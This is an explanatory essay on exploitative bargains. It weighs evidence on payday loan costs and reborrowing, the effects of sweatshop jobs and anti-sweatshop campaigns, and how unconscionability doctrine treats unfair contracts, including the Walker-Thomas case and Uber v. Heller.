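Delaying payment partly answers Rippon's objection. Someone who needs $2,400 by Friday can't get it from a tax credit paid over five years, so her landlord has little reason to suggest donating. But a moneylender can wait, and could accept five government payments of $10,000 as good collateral for a loan, so he would still have a reason to suggest it.

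## High-cost loans: whether borrowers know what they agree to

Someone short of money before payday can borrow instead of selling something, and the lender then has the stronger position, as the user did in the van sale. The van's seller knew exactly what she was giving up for her $2,600, but a borrower signing for a short-term loan has to predict its cost, which depends on how long she takes to repay it.

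### A $300 loan

A payday loan is a small loan, usually of $500 or less, that is due on the borrower's next payday. The borrower shows proof of income and leaves a cheque for the loan plus a fee, dated for payday. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, gives a typical example in *What are the costs and fees for a payday loan?* Someone borrows $300 for two weeks at $15 per $100, so she owes $345, including a $45 fee. A year has 26 two-week periods, so the annual percentage rate (APR) is 26 × 15 percent, or 390 percent.

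If she can't find $345 on payday, some states let her pay $45 to put off the debt for another two weeks. The $45 doesn't reduce the $300 she owes.

| Renewals | Weeks in debt | Total fees | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | $45 | $345 |
| 1 | 4 | $90 | $390 |
| 3 | 8 | $180 | $480 |
| 5 | 12 | $270 | $570 |
| 7 | 16 | $360 | $660 |

The APR is 390 percent in every row, so knowing it doesn't help her work out what she will pay. Indiana forbids renewals, but a borrower there can repay one loan and immediately take out another, which has much the same effect. According to J-PAL's *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions*, American borrowers renew or replace more than 80 percent of payday loans within eight weeks.

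Melzer found in *The Real Costs of Credit Access* (2011) that about a quarter of borrowers took one or two of these loans a year, while 30 percent took at least 12. He estimated that about 40 percent paid $500 or more a year in fees.

### What the fee pays for

A high annual rate doesn't by itself make a loan's price unfair, because even the competitive price in Wertheimer's test has to cover lenders' costs. Liberty Street Economics' *The Unintended Effects of Interest Rate Caps* (2026) explains that lenders charge risky borrowers more because they expect more of them to default. Each loan also has a fixed cost, which is harder to recover on a small loan.

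Suppose a lender makes 100 two-week loans of $300 and two borrowers repay nothing. At 36 percent a year, the fee on each loan is about $4.15. The other 98 borrowers pay about $407 in total fees, but the two defaults cost $600, so the lender loses money before paying staff or rent. With a $45 fee, the lender collects $4,410, which leaves $3,810 after the defaults, or about $38 a loan. Whether $45 is a fair price depends on how much of that $38 is profit.

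Defaults can be far more common than this. Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, studied a South African lender that charged 200 percent a year on four-month loans, so someone who borrowed $100 had to repay $147. About 20 percent of new borrowers defaulted. If those who defaulted had repaid nothing, the lender would have collected about $118 for every $100 it lent, before its other costs.

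Competition doesn't seem to lower prices much in Indiana. State law allows a fee of 15 percent on the first $250 and 13 percent on the next $150, so a $300 loan can cost up to $44, and the major lenders all charge the maximum. They may face little pressure to compete on price, or their costs may be too high for anyone to charge less.

### Whether borrowers foresee the renewals

A borrower who expects to pay $345 and ends up paying $570 has made a much worse bargain than she thought. The economists Hunt Allcott, Joshua Kim, Dmitry Taubinsky and Jonathan Zinman tested how common this mistake is. In early 2019 they asked 1,205 customers at 41 branches of a large Indiana lender whether they would borrow again within eight weeks. The customers predicted a reborrowing rate of 70 percent, and lending records showed an actual rate of 74 percent.

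Individual mistakes in opposite directions could cancel out in this average. The average also masks a large difference between new and experienced customers. People who had taken three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points.

The economists also tested whether people wanted to borrow less than they did. They offered customers a choice between a guaranteed sum of money and a reward of $100 if they took out no more loans for eight weeks. Customers thought they had a 30 percent chance of staying out of debt without the reward and a 50 percent chance with it. The reward should therefore be worth between $30 and $50 to someone who has no self-control problem and doesn't mind risk. Customers valued it about 30 percent more than such a person would, which suggests that they also wanted it as a reason not to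 borrow. Over half said they would very much like extra motivation to avoid payday loans. In fact the reward hardly worked, and 70 percent of those offered it borrowed again.

Most experienced borrowers seem to know roughly what they are agreeing to, even though many wish they would stop borrowing. New borrowers are much more likely to be wrong about the cost.

The economists used these results to model three possible laws. They found that a ban on payday loans or a tighter limit on loan size could leave borrowers worse off, presumably because many people use the loans knowing what they will cost. A rule that made people wait 30 days after three loans in a row seemed to help, because it pushed them to repay sooner, which they wanted to do. In the $300 example, the borrower would pay at most $135 in fees before the break. These conclusions depend on treating the wish to borrow less as a better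 guide to people's interests than the decision to borrow again, which is plausible but which a survey cannot prove.

### What "predatory" could mean

People call loans predatory for at least four different reasons, and some of these have nothing to do with defective consent.

| Meaning | Example | Is the borrower's consent valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A lender advertises a free loan but nearly everyone pays a fee | No, if she relied on the claim |
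| Reliance on mistakes | A lender profits because new customers wrongly expect to repay in two weeks | Doubtful, especially if the lender encourages the mistake |
| Terms designed so that she can't repay | A lender demands $345 from a pay packet that she needs for rent | Yes, if she expects to renew; otherwise doubtful |
| High price | A lender charges $45 when $20 would cover costs and a normal profit | Yes |

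A lender can deceive a borrower with an accurate number. In *My payday lender told me my loan would only cost 15 percent*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau answers a borrower whose lender said the APR of almost 400 percent didn't matter. The loan does cost 15 percent for two weeks, but a borrower who compares that with the yearly rate on a credit card will think the payday loan is cheaper.

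Apps that advance part of a worker's wages before payday raise the same problem. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026), an advocacy group, reports that some apps advertise "0% APR" although up to 90 percent of users pay fees. Some also delay the money unless the user pays for faster delivery. *10 million Americans are using payday advance loan apps* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an analysis of 10,000 consumers' bank transactions by the Center for Responsible Lending, another advocacy group. The center found fees or "tips" on 96 percent of advances, at an average APR of 232 percent. The yearly cost was about $208, which is less than five $45 payday fees.

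The tips are an unusual price because users can refuse to pay them. One app, EarnIn, suggests a default tip of up to $11 on a $100 advance, according to the Center for Responsible Lending (2025). If the advance lasts one week, an $11 tip amounts to an APR of 572 percent. Someone who leaves the tip in place may want to pay it, but she may also have missed the option to change it or feared that the app would refuse her next time. If the company is counting on her to miss that option, it is relying on her mistake, even if it tells no lies.

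Relying on a borrower's mistake is harder to judge than lying to her. A new borrower who reads the contract knows that the fee is $45. Her mistake is about her own future, because she will pay the fee more times than she expects. Her consent may be enough to make her owe the $45, but it is weak grounds for saying she gave up any complaint about paying $270. Her complaint is stronger if the lender knows from its records that customers like her usually renew, yet tells her to think of the loan as lasting two weeks.

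Some critics think the business depends on loans that people can't repay. Stanley argues in *Payday Lending* that lenders cannot profit if borrowers repay quickly. Even if he is right, lenders don't necessarily depend on borrowers' mistakes, because most of the Indiana borrowers expected to borrow again. A borrower who plans to take three months to repay is in effect choosing a three-month loan at a very high price. Her consent may be valid, though a loan with gradual repayments would surely suit her better.

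If the only objection to the loan is its price, the borrower is in the same position as the van seller. Calling the loan predatory doesn't show that the price is unfair, or that charging an unfair price is wrong when the borrower consents to it.

### Whether the loans help

A simple comparison of borrowers with everyone else would be misleading. People borrow when they are already in trouble, so borrowers would look worse off even if the loans helped them. Marketplace's *Struggling consumers are increasingly turning to high-cost credit for basic needs* (2026) describes a survey in which about 30 percent of people who had trouble affording a necessity said they had taken out a payday loan, compared with 4 percent of other people.

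Karlan and Zinman avoided this problem with an experiment. Their South African lender identified 787 applicants whom it had narrowly rejected, and a computer chose 325 of them at random to be reconsidered. Loan officers could still refuse them, and 53 percent of this group got a loan, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Surveyors who didn't know about the experiment interviewed 626 of the applicants' households six to twelve months later.

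Applicants who got a second look were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job, and their households were 5.8 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month. Since only about half of them got a loan, the effect of a loan itself was probably about twice as large. Everyone had a job when they applied, and many borrowers spent the money on transport, so the loans may have helped people keep getting to work. Applicants who got a second look also scored somewhat worse on measures of stress and depression. Their credit scores were no lower two years later, which is evidence against a slow-building debt trap.

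This is the best-designed study of whether expensive credit helps people, but the loans were not payday loans. Borrowers repaid in four equal instalments rather than all at once, and the annual rate was about half that of the $300 loan.

The American evidence is more mixed. In *Payday lenders*, Morse (2011) studied Californian communities after natural disasters, when foreclosures rose by 4.5 per 1,000 homes. Nearby payday lenders prevented 1.0 to 1.3 of these additional foreclosures. She warns that many people borrow for reasons other than emergencies.

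Melzer found the opposite in ordinary times. He compared households within Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York, which banned payday loans, according to whether they lived near the border of a state that allowed them or farther away. Among families earning $15,000 to $50,000, easy access to the loans made trouble paying bills about 25 percent more common. Richer families near the border, who rarely take out such loans, showed no similar effect.

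That increase is surprisingly large. Melzer assumes that about a tenth of these households borrowed, and calculates that 62 percent of the borrowers would need to have trouble paying bills to produce it, when the normal rate is about 20 percent. Fees of a few hundred dollars a year might not explain this. He suggests that banks may be part of the reason, since other research found that they charged more for bounced cheques where payday loans were available. If so, the loans could hurt people who never took one, much as Rippon thinks a kidney market could hurt people who never sell a kidney.

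High-cost loans can also harm people other than the borrower. *Spillovers from Costly Credit* (Melzer, 2018) found that households near payday lenders used more food assistance and fell behind more often on child support. A borrower's consent doesn't remove her children's grounds for complaint.

Morse and Melzer could both be right. A loan can help a borrower keep their house after a flood, when they have a sudden expense and a normal income to repay the loan from. It is much less useful to someone whose wages fall short every month, because the fee makes the next month's gap bigger.

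### Rate caps

Several American states have capped the annual rate on such loans at 36 percent, which is far too low for lenders to keep offering the $300 loan in its present form. Chakrabarti, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Less for You, More for Me*, examined the credit records of nearly four million households in three states that adopted caps and seven that didn't. Among the tenth of borrowers with the lowest credit scores, debt fell by about 17 percent and the number of accounts by about 20 percent, relative to similar borrowers in the states without caps. Banks and credit unions were exempt from the caps but did not replace the lost lending. Somewhat safer borrowers got more credit than before.

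The riskiest borrowers were just as likely to be behind on their debts after the caps as before. Chakrabarti and colleagues think this casts doubt on the claim that caps protect people. But if the loans had been helping people keep up with their debts, we would expect more of them to fall behind once the loans disappeared, and there was no clear sign of that either. Ordinary credit records also miss many payday loans. The results are good evidence that caps reduce lending to risky borrowers, but weaker evidence about whether those borrowers end up better or worse off.

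The main argument against caps is that some borrowers will turn to something worse. Edmiston, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, warned in 2011 that restrictions could force people into more costly credit. Suppose a woman has written two cheques that are about to bounce, and her bank charges $35 for each. A loan that costs her $45 saves her $25 if she repays it on time, and she loses that saving if a cap makes the loan unavailable. She might instead go to a pawnbroker, who can still charge up to 240 percent in Illinois despite the state's cap, and risk losing whatever she pawns.

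Radcliffe-Richards and colleagues made the same argument about kidney sales, and it depends on the borrower being right about which option is best. If she renews the loan five times, she pays $270 in fees to avoid $70 in bank charges, so a cap saves her $200. The argument is therefore strongest for people who repay quickly or know that they won't, and weakest for new customers who misjudge how long they will take to repay.

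Supporters of the Illinois cap point to what borrowers save. According to the flyer *Illinois's Predatory Loan Prevention Act*, people in the state paid $607.4 million in interest and fees on four kinds of high-cost loan in 2019 and only $1,279 in 2022. If lenders had kept making the same loans at 36 percent, borrowers would still have paid many millions, so these loans must have almost vanished. The savings therefore have to be weighed against what people would have done with the borrowed money. In a poll reported in Woodstock Institute's *The Predatory Loan Prevention Act is Working*, more than three-quarters of respondents said they had met their need for cash without cutting back on essentials. The institute supports the cap and acknowledges that it has no comparable figures from before the cap.

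A bill in Congress would extend the 36 percent cap nationwide. *Credit card cap* (Higham, 2026) reports that President Trump and some lawmakers from both parties want a 10 percent cap on credit card interest. That cap had not taken effect by November 2026. Cardholders who pay interest pay about 22 percent on average, so a 10 percent cap would affect ordinary borrowers as well as the riskiest ones. If card companies responded as high-cost lenders did to the state caps, many more people would lose access to credit, including some who now use a card to avoid payday loans.

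## Sweatshop jobs: whether outsiders should block or improve the deal

A minimum wage, like a rate cap, forbids bargains that some people would otherwise accept. Much of the debate over such rules concerns sweatshops, where pay is low, hours are long and conditions are often dangerous. The usual examples are factories in poor countries that make clothes and shoes for export. Defenders of sweatshops say these jobs, though bad, are better than anything else the workers could find.

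### What a factory job did for Ethiopian workers

The best evidence on factory jobs, as on loans, comes from an experiment. Blattman and Dercon (2016), in *Occupational Choice in Early Industrializing Societies*, persuaded five Ethiopian firms to hire by lottery. The firms bottled water, grew vegetables and flowers, and made shoes and clothes. The lottery gave 304 of the 947 applicants a job offer, 285 a grant of about $300 with five days of business training, and 358 neither. Most applicants were unemployed women in their early twenties, and the jobs typically paid $1 to $1.50 a day for 45 to 50 hours of work a week.

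Nearly a third of the people offered a job turned it down or quit within a month, and 77 percent had left within a year, often before they had found other work. After a year, those offered a job were earning about 9 percent more per week than those who got neither a job offer nor a grant. But the margin of error runs from about 17 percent less to 35 percent more, so the experiment found no clear gain, though a fairly large one is possible.

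The damage to health was clearer. Of those offered a job, 7.3 percent reported great difficulty with a simple activity such as lifting something heavy or walking a short distance, compared with 4 percent of those who got nothing. Each extra month of factory work raised the risk by about 1.1 percentage points. Applicants described their own health and knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers.

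The grant did more for incomes, raising earnings by a third, or about $1 a week. At the end of the year, only 9 percent of recipients were doing industrial work, compared with 20 percent of those who got nothing. Evidently, some people had been taking factory jobs because they lacked the money to start something else.

Blattman, Dercon and Franklin (2020), in *Impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial jobs on youth*, reached 84 percent of the applicants after five years. The job offer had no detectable lasting effect on income, employment or health, and only about one person in six was still in factory work. The benefits of the grant had disappeared too. In other Ethiopian trials, with different firms and applicants, factory jobs raised earnings in the short run, so the five firms may not be typical.

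The applicants may still have had good reason to accept. Blattman and Dercon think many used the job to get through a difficult period. They measured earnings 11 and 13 months after the offer, so they missed the first few weeks, when a wage would have mattered most to someone with no other income. Many of these workers may have wanted only a few weeks' pay from the job, though that is a much smaller benefit than a way out of poverty.

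### The argument from choice

In *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007), Zwolinski argues that a worker who takes a sweatshop job is exercising her autonomy, because she is deciding how to pursue her aims with the options she has. Her choice is also evidence of what she prefers. If she chose the factory over farm labour, she presumably thinks the factory is better for her, even if her options are so poor that we hesitate to call the choice free. Both points give governments and boycott groups a reason not to take the job away, even if the employer is treating her unfairly. Ferguson raised the separate question of whether her agreement also waives her claim to fair pay.

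Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Exploitation, Social Justice* gives a version of the argument in which workers' eagerness to accept sweatshop jobs is evidence that they strongly prefer them. Most of the Ethiopian applicants accepted, but most of those who did then quit, which was also a choice. Few had known much about the work beforehand, and many learned the wage only when the firm hired them. Their acceptance is therefore weak evidence that the job was good for them.

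But this is also a poor reason for a ban, because workers who find the job intolerable can already quit. A ban mainly affects people who would have stayed, or who have nowhere else to go that month. In Ethiopia, workers who stayed longer tended to have less experience of formal work and lower scores on tests of memory and attention, which suggests that they had fewer alternatives.

The philosopher Michael Kates doubts that workers' individual choices show which rules they want. Suppose a factory pays 100 people $10 a week and could still make a profit at $12. Anyone who holds out alone for $12 loses the job to someone waiting for it, so everyone accepts $10. All 100 might still vote for a law requiring $12, which would help them get what they want. Preiss, another critic of Zwolinski, also denies that opposing sweatshop conditions disrespects workers' autonomy.

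Jessica Flanigan, a philosopher who defends workers' freedom to take these jobs, replies that other workers face coordination problems too, and we still regard their decisions about jobs as choices. She thinks officials should promote alternatives to sweatshop work without using coercive regulation to limit what workers and employers can agree to. In her view, such limits are morally risky and may not make workers better off.

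Kates seems right that we can't tell from a worker's accepting $10 whether she would support a law requiring $12. But she might not, since she could lose her job. The people queuing outside could also lose their chance of a job, and a vote among current employees would leave them out. Asking both groups would be better than inferring their views from the fact that people take the jobs.

### Banning, withdrawing and pressing for more

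Zwolinski's argument is strongest against people who would remove the job. Outsiders have other choices, which can have very different effects on a worker who earns $10 a week and could earn $8 elsewhere.

| What outsiders do | Effect on the worker |
|---|---|
| Ban the job | She loses $2 a week |
| Refuse to buy from the factory | Nothing changes if other customers replace them; she loses $2 if the factory closes |
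| Press the factory to pay $12 | She gains $2 if she keeps her job and loses $2 if she doesn't |
| Help her find or create better work | She gains if she takes it, and can still choose the factory |

A shopper who stops buying the factory's shirts avoids taking part in an unfair deal, but the worker gets nothing from that. If enough shoppers do the same, the boycott has much the same effect as a ban. Campaigners for higher pay instead want the company to stay and improve its offer. Boycotts and pay campaigns can be hard to separate in practice, since campaigners often back their demands with a threat to take business away.

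Zwolinski is sceptical of some of these campaigns too, at least when they rest on the claim that workers have a moral right to better conditions. Yet a worker who prefers $10 to $8 surely prefers $12 to $10. The only reason her choice gives outsiders not to push for a raise is that she might lose the job as a result.

Faraci's view that outsiders should sometimes allow a wrong in order to do more good is plausible if they can only block or permit the job. It is a much weaker reason for inaction if they can get the wage raised. They can also add to the worker's options, as Flanigan recommends. After a year, the Ethiopian grant had more than halved the share of people in industrial work without closing any factories, though its effect on earnings didn't last.

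### What happened when campaigns raised pay

In the 1990s the United States threatened to withdraw Indonesia's tariff privileges over concerns about workers' rights, and the Indonesian government responded by doubling the minimum wage in real terms. Activists also campaigned against companies that made textiles, clothes and shoes there, including suppliers of Nike.

Harrison and Scorse (2004), in *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, separated the effects of the minimum wage and the campaigns by comparing industries. The minimum wage covered all manufacturers, so if pay rose faster at exporting and foreign-owned plants in the targeted industries than at similar plants in other industries, the campaigns were probably responsible. They estimate that the minimum wage raised unskilled workers' real pay by 25 percent between 1990 and 1996 and cut their employment by as much as 10 percentage points. The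 campaigns added another 10 to 20 percent to pay at the targeted plants without a significant overall loss of jobs.

More of the targeted plants closed, but the surviving ones hired enough people to offset the lost jobs. That hiring did not help workers whose plants closed unless they got one of the new jobs. In a later paper, *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010), Harrison and Scorse again found large wage gains and no significant effect on employment, along with lower profits, less investment and more closures among smaller plants.

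In *The impact of anti‐sweatshop activism on employment*, Makioka (2021) finds that activism did reduce employment at multinationals in Indonesia, and argues that earlier researchers missed this because the targeted firms differed in other ways from the firms they used for comparison. *Bangladesh's garment workers and the problem of unintended consequences*, from the IEA, a British free-market institute, puts Makioka's estimate of the reduction at 30 percent. If that is right, the Indonesian campaigns reduced employment much more than it first appeared.

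Evidence from Bangladesh is also mixed. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building, which housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Western clothing brands then made two agreements to enforce fire and building safety at their suppliers, and the government raised the minimum wage. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, compared garment workers with other workers, in the main garment districts and elsewhere, before and after the collapse. Working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations, a large change, and wages rose by about 10 percent.

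Grier, Mahmood and Powell (2023), in *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, looked at jobs instead. They used a weighted mix of other countries to estimate how Bangladesh's garment industry would have grown without the disaster and the activism that followed. By 2016 the industry had 33.3 percent fewer factories than this estimate, and by 2017 it employed 28.3 percent fewer people. This shortfall would include many people factories never hired, rather than people who lost jobs. The method also can't easily separate the effect of the safety agreements from that of anything else that hurt the industry in those years.

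### How many lost jobs a raise is worth

Suppose a campaign succeeds in raising the wage from $10 to $12 at the factory with 100 workers. What a worker gains from her job is the difference between her wage and what she would earn without it. If she could earn $8 elsewhere, the raise doubles her gain from $2 to $4, while losing the job reduces it to nothing. If the old wage is *w*, the new wage is *v* and the workers could each earn *b* elsewhere, they come out ahead as a group as long as the share of jobs lost is less than

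(*v* − *w*) / (*v* − *b*)

With $8 available elsewhere, this is 2/4, or 50 percent. With only $2 available, it is 2/10, or 20 percent.

| Jobs lost | Change in workers' total weekly gain if they could earn $8 elsewhere | The same if they could earn $2 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +$200 | +$200 |
| 10 | +$160 | +$100 |
| 20 | +$120 | $0 |
| 50 | $0 | −$300 |
| 100 | −$200 | −$800 |

Losing 20 jobs is therefore a good bargain for the group in one town and no improvement in another. The philosophers Mathew Coakley and Michael Kates have made a similar argument against defenders of sweatshops. They argue that even if regulation eliminates jobs, it may not harm workers overall, because those who keep their jobs gain.

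But the total doesn't show who loses. If 40 people lose their jobs in the $8 case, the group is $40 a week better off, but those 40 are now the poorest of the original workers. Someone who counts their losses three times as heavily as the others' gains would accept the raise only if fewer than 25 people lost their jobs. Someone who thinks it is wrong to make any of these workers worse off for the sake of the rest would object to even one job loss.

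The same formula gives a rough estimate for Bangladesh. If wages rose by 10 percent and employment fell by 28.3 percent, workers as a group gained money only if those without garment jobs could earn at least three-quarters of the old wage elsewhere. This estimate combines results from two separate studies and leaves out the value of safer buildings, which were the purpose of the agreements.

It is hard to know what people could earn elsewhere. In the Ethiopian experiment, people outside industrial work earned an average of about 28 birr a week. Among those who worked at least five hours, the average was about 55 birr, close to what industrial workers earned. A worker who loses a factory job might therefore lose nearly all their earnings or almost none.

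### Whether the employer can afford to pay more

Snyder thinks employers have a duty to help meet their workers' basic needs, as far as they reasonably can. His account is easier to apply to a job than to the sale of a van or an apple. Someone who spends 48 hours a week in a factory has little time to earn a living anywhere else, so it is more reasonable to expect their employer to provide one.

The political theorist Robert Mayer points out that competition may prevent a single firm from paying its workers more. Suppose a factory sells shirts to a retailer for $5 each. Cloth and other costs come to $4.60 and labour to 30 cents, which leaves a profit of 10 cents. The factory could survive a 20 percent raise, which would cost 6 cents a shirt. A 50 percent raise would cost 15 cents, so the factory would lose 5 cents on every shirt. If it charged more, the retailer could buy from a competitor.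 The workers may still be getting too little, but it is hard to blame the owner for not offering a wage that would close the factory.

Whether this excuse holds depends on the firm's accounts, and employers have a motive to exaggerate. In Indonesia, profits fell at the targeted firms and smaller plants were more likely to close, so some owners probably could afford a raise and others could not. The Ethiopian managers were reluctant to raise wages even though most new workers quit, because they could easily find replacements who needed almost no training. Their reluctance therefore doesn't show that they couldn't afford higher pay.

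Even if the factory can't pay, its customer might be able to. A retailer that sells the shirt for $20 could fund the 50 percent raise by paying the factory an extra 15 cents per shirt, less than 1 percent of the price. The retailer would need to make sure the money reached the workers. If the retailer also faces tight competition, a rule covering all the factories in a country would stop them from undercutting one another, but retailers could still move their orders abroad.

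## When courts refuse to enforce an unfair contract

Minimum wages and rate caps apply before people make a deal, but under the doctrine of unconscionability, a court may later refuse to enforce a contract that was grossly unfair when the parties made it. The main American rule for sales of goods, which would cover the van, is section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every state has adopted.

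### How the doctrine works

Judges usually look both at how the parties reached their agreement and at what they agreed to. Procedural unconscionability is a fault in the bargaining, such as an important term hidden in small print, while substantive unconscionability is a fault in the terms, such as an abusive interest rate. Spector (2005), in *A Contractarian Approach to Unconscionability*, traces both names to the law professor Arthur Leff. The fault in the bargaining can be milder than fraud or duress, either of which would defeat a contract even if its terms were fair.

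Most American courts want some evidence of both. Many use a sliding scale, so the worse the terms are, the less a judge needs to find wrong with the bargaining. LexPlug's summary of the California case *Carboni v. Arrospide* gives the example of a loan at 200 percent interest, a rate so high that fairly modest evidence of unequal bargaining power would be enough.

Open Casebook's *Unconscionablity and Unfairness* explains that Section 2-302 doesn't define "unconscionable" and leaves the decision to the judge rather than a jury. The judge may refuse to enforce the contract, enforce it without the unfair clause, or limit the clause to avoid an unconscionable result. NCLC's *Installment Loans* (2015) quotes a California statute that gives judges the same choices for other kinds of contracts. In *Carboni v. Arrospide*, the trial court allowed the lender only 24 percent annual interest. On $1,000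 owed for a year, that cuts the interest from $2,000 to $240.

### Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture

In the best-known American case, Ora Lee Williams bought beds, curtains, a washing machine and other household items on credit from the Walker-Thomas Furniture Company in Washington, D.C., between 1957 and 1962. She was raising seven children on $218 a month in public assistance. According to *Race, Unconscionability, and Contractual Equality* (Tsuruda, 2025), she signed the store's printed forms in blank at her front door and got no copies.

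The store kept ownership of each item until she had paid for it. A clause in very small print also spread every payment across all the items she still owed on, so she couldn't finish paying for any item until she had paid for all of them. Lawyers call this a cross-collateral clause, because each purchase serves as security for the others.

Suppose a customer who owes $10 on a bed buys a $400 stereo, and the store divides each payment in proportion to the two balances.

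| Paid since buying the stereo | Total still owed | Owed on the bed if payments go to the oldest debt first | Owed on the bed under the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $410 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| $50 | $360 | $0 | $8.78 |
| $200 | $210 | $0 | $5.12 |
| $400 | $10 | $0 | $0.24 |

If she then doesn't pay the final $10, the store can take back both the stereo and the bed, even though she owes only 24 cents on the bed.

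Williams owed $164 in April 1962, when she bought a stereo for $514.95. The store knew how little money she had, because the back of the contract listed her income and the name of her social worker. She soon missed a payment, and the store sued to recover everything she had bought since December 1957. Marshals took the stereo, a bed, a chest of drawers and the washing machine before she could contest the claim. She had paid $1,400 towards purchases of $1,800.

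A local appeals court condemned the store's conduct but thought it had no legal power to help her. The D.C. Circuit's *Ora Lee Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Company* (1965) held that courts did have this power. It described unconscionability as "an absence of meaningful choice" for one side, together with terms that unreasonably favour the other. The judges sent the case back for a trial on whether her contracts met that description, but the parties settled and the store paid her $200, so no court ever ruled that the contracts were unconscionable. *The Rise and Fall of Unconscionability as the 'Law of the Poor'* (Fleming, 2014) recounts that local lawmakers later banned the clause.

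Williams might have lost at trial. The D.C. Circuit wanted judges to compare the terms with the business practices of the time and place, and Tsuruda thinks such clauses were probably normal among stores that sold to poor people. Downtown department stores offered better terms, but seldom to customers like Williams. She may also have understood the risk and bought the stereo anyway, as the dissenting judge believed.

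### An Uber driver and a ship in danger

In the Supreme Court of Canada case *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), a food-delivery driver wanted to sue Uber in Ontario. According to Lerners' *Heller v. Uber in the SCC, Part 3*, his standard contract required him to take any dispute to arbitration in the Netherlands, and he would have had to pay US$14,500 up front to do so. The contract didn't mention this fee.

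A majority of the Supreme Court of Canada refused to enforce the clause because the parties had unequal bargaining power and the bargain was "improvident", meaning that it unduly favoured the stronger side or disadvantaged the weaker one. Girgis (2020) notes that the unfairness does not have to be gross. The majority also held that the stronger side need not have intended to take advantage of anyone. One judge would have struck down the clause for denying the driver access to justice, and another would have held him to his agreement.

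Williams and the driver each signed a form they had no real chance to negotiate, with a term they could easily have missed. The van's seller knew exactly what she was agreeing to, and her position is more like that of a captain whose ship is in danger.

In *Wilders Steamship Co. v. The Brigantine Lurline*, a steamship captain's terms for pulling a grounded ship free were "$5000 or no hawser" (a heavy rope). The other captain protested that his ship had been worth no more than $4,000, but he signed because he thought he was about to lose it and that nobody else could help.

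Admiralty courts, which hear shipping disputes, generally presume that a rescue agreement is fair, but they can set one aside if it is clearly unfair and fix a reasonable reward instead. In the English case *The Port Caledonia and The Anna* (1903), a tug's master demanded "£1,000 or no rope", and the judge awarded him £200.

Captains at sea must try to save lives, but they have no general duty to save other people's ships, so the tug's master was threatening only to withhold a service he was free to withhold. By Ferguson's definition that isn't coercion, and the captain in distress fully understood the price, but the court still reduced it. The case is an example of a long-established rule under which a clear-headed agreement isn't enough to justify the price. It doesn't refute Ferguson, whose argument is about morality rather than law.

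### The "abusive" standard in consumer finance

The closest American statute to the philosophers' idea of taking unfair advantage covers financial products. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 prohibits "abusive" acts by lenders and other consumer-finance companies. A company acts abusively if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term. It also does so if it takes "unreasonable advantage" of any of the following:

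- the consumer's lack of understanding of the product's risks, costs or conditions
- her inability to protect her own interests when choosing or using the product
- her reasonable reliance on the company to act in her interests

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can enforce this standard itself, so a borrower doesn't have to wait until a lender sues her. A payday lender that counts on new customers to misjudge how often they will renew their loans may be taking advantage of their lack of understanding. The wording about inability to protect one's interests could also cover a borrower who understands the cost but has no other way to get the money.

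Congress did not say how much advantage is unreasonable. In 2023 the bureau issued a policy statement that treated unequal bargaining power as one of the things a company could unreasonably exploit. It withdrew the statement in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statute is unchanged, but companies and borrowers now know less about how the bureau will apply it. The statute wouldn't apply to the user, who is only buying a van.

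### Whether a court would help the van's seller

| Feature of the sale | Effect on the seller's case |
|---|---|
| She understood the only important term, the price | Weakens it |
| The user told no lies | Weakens it |
| She would have been evicted without the money | Helps, if the judge thinks she had no meaningful choice |
| She got 43 percent of the ordinary price | Helps |
| She has already handed over the van | Usually ends it |

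An American court would probably not intervene in the van sale. According to the official comment on section 2-302, the section is meant to prevent oppression and unfair surprise, not to disturb the results of superior bargaining power. Much of what happened in the sale was a result of superior bargaining power.

The seller would still have an argument. Tsuruda cites a New York court that refused to enforce a lease in 1975, partly because a family with an infant had no other shelter. In 1990, a New Jersey court refused to enforce a "foolish and ruinous" sale and lease that one party had mistakenly believed would rescue them financially. Judges are also more willing to reject prices than many lawyers assume. In *Unconscionability's Greatly Exaggerated Death*, Russell documents recent decisions that voided or rewrote payday loans, overdraft fees and mortgages because of their core terms. The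 seller's chances might be better in Canada, where she wouldn't have to show gross unfairness.

Spector notes that some European legal systems have a similar doctrine, *laesio enormis*, which grew out of Roman law. In its classic form, a seller who received less than half the just price could undo the sale unless the buyer paid the difference. The van's seller would qualify at $2,600, since half of $6,000 is $3,000.

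Timing is a bigger obstacle than price. In the prevailing American view, which *Unconscionability as a Sword* criticises, the weaker side can use the doctrine as a "shield" against someone trying to enforce a contract, but can't use it to sue for compensation. People usually exchange a used van for money on the spot, which leaves nothing to enforce. The doctrine could help the seller if she signed a contract on Wednesday to hand over the van on Friday, then got an offer of $4,000 on Thursday. She could refuse to deliver the van and raise unconscionability if the user sued.

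### Why many exploitative bargains are enforceable

One reason, as the van sale shows, is that courts look for a flaw in the bargaining and often don't count desperation as one. They also tend to judge terms by what is normal in the market. Tsuruda uses *Contract Buyers League v. F & F Investment*, a 1969 Chicago case, to show how much unfairness that standard can leave out.

Segregation and discriminatory lending had kept most Black families in the city from getting ordinary mortgages. Investors bought houses and resold them to Black buyers on instalment contracts, in some cases for almost twice what they had paid. A buyer got title only after the last payment and could be evicted for paying late. The court held that this could be unlawful discrimination under a civil rights law of 1866 but refused to call the contracts unconscionable. It thought that the buyers had not been in "absolute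 need" and that differences in education and experience were part of everyday business.

When every seller in a market does the same thing, a judge who relies on normal practice will find nothing unusual. Wertheimer's hypothetical market would be a better standard here, because it could leave out the pressure that segregation created. Courts could have used the prices white buyers paid for similar houses as a benchmark.

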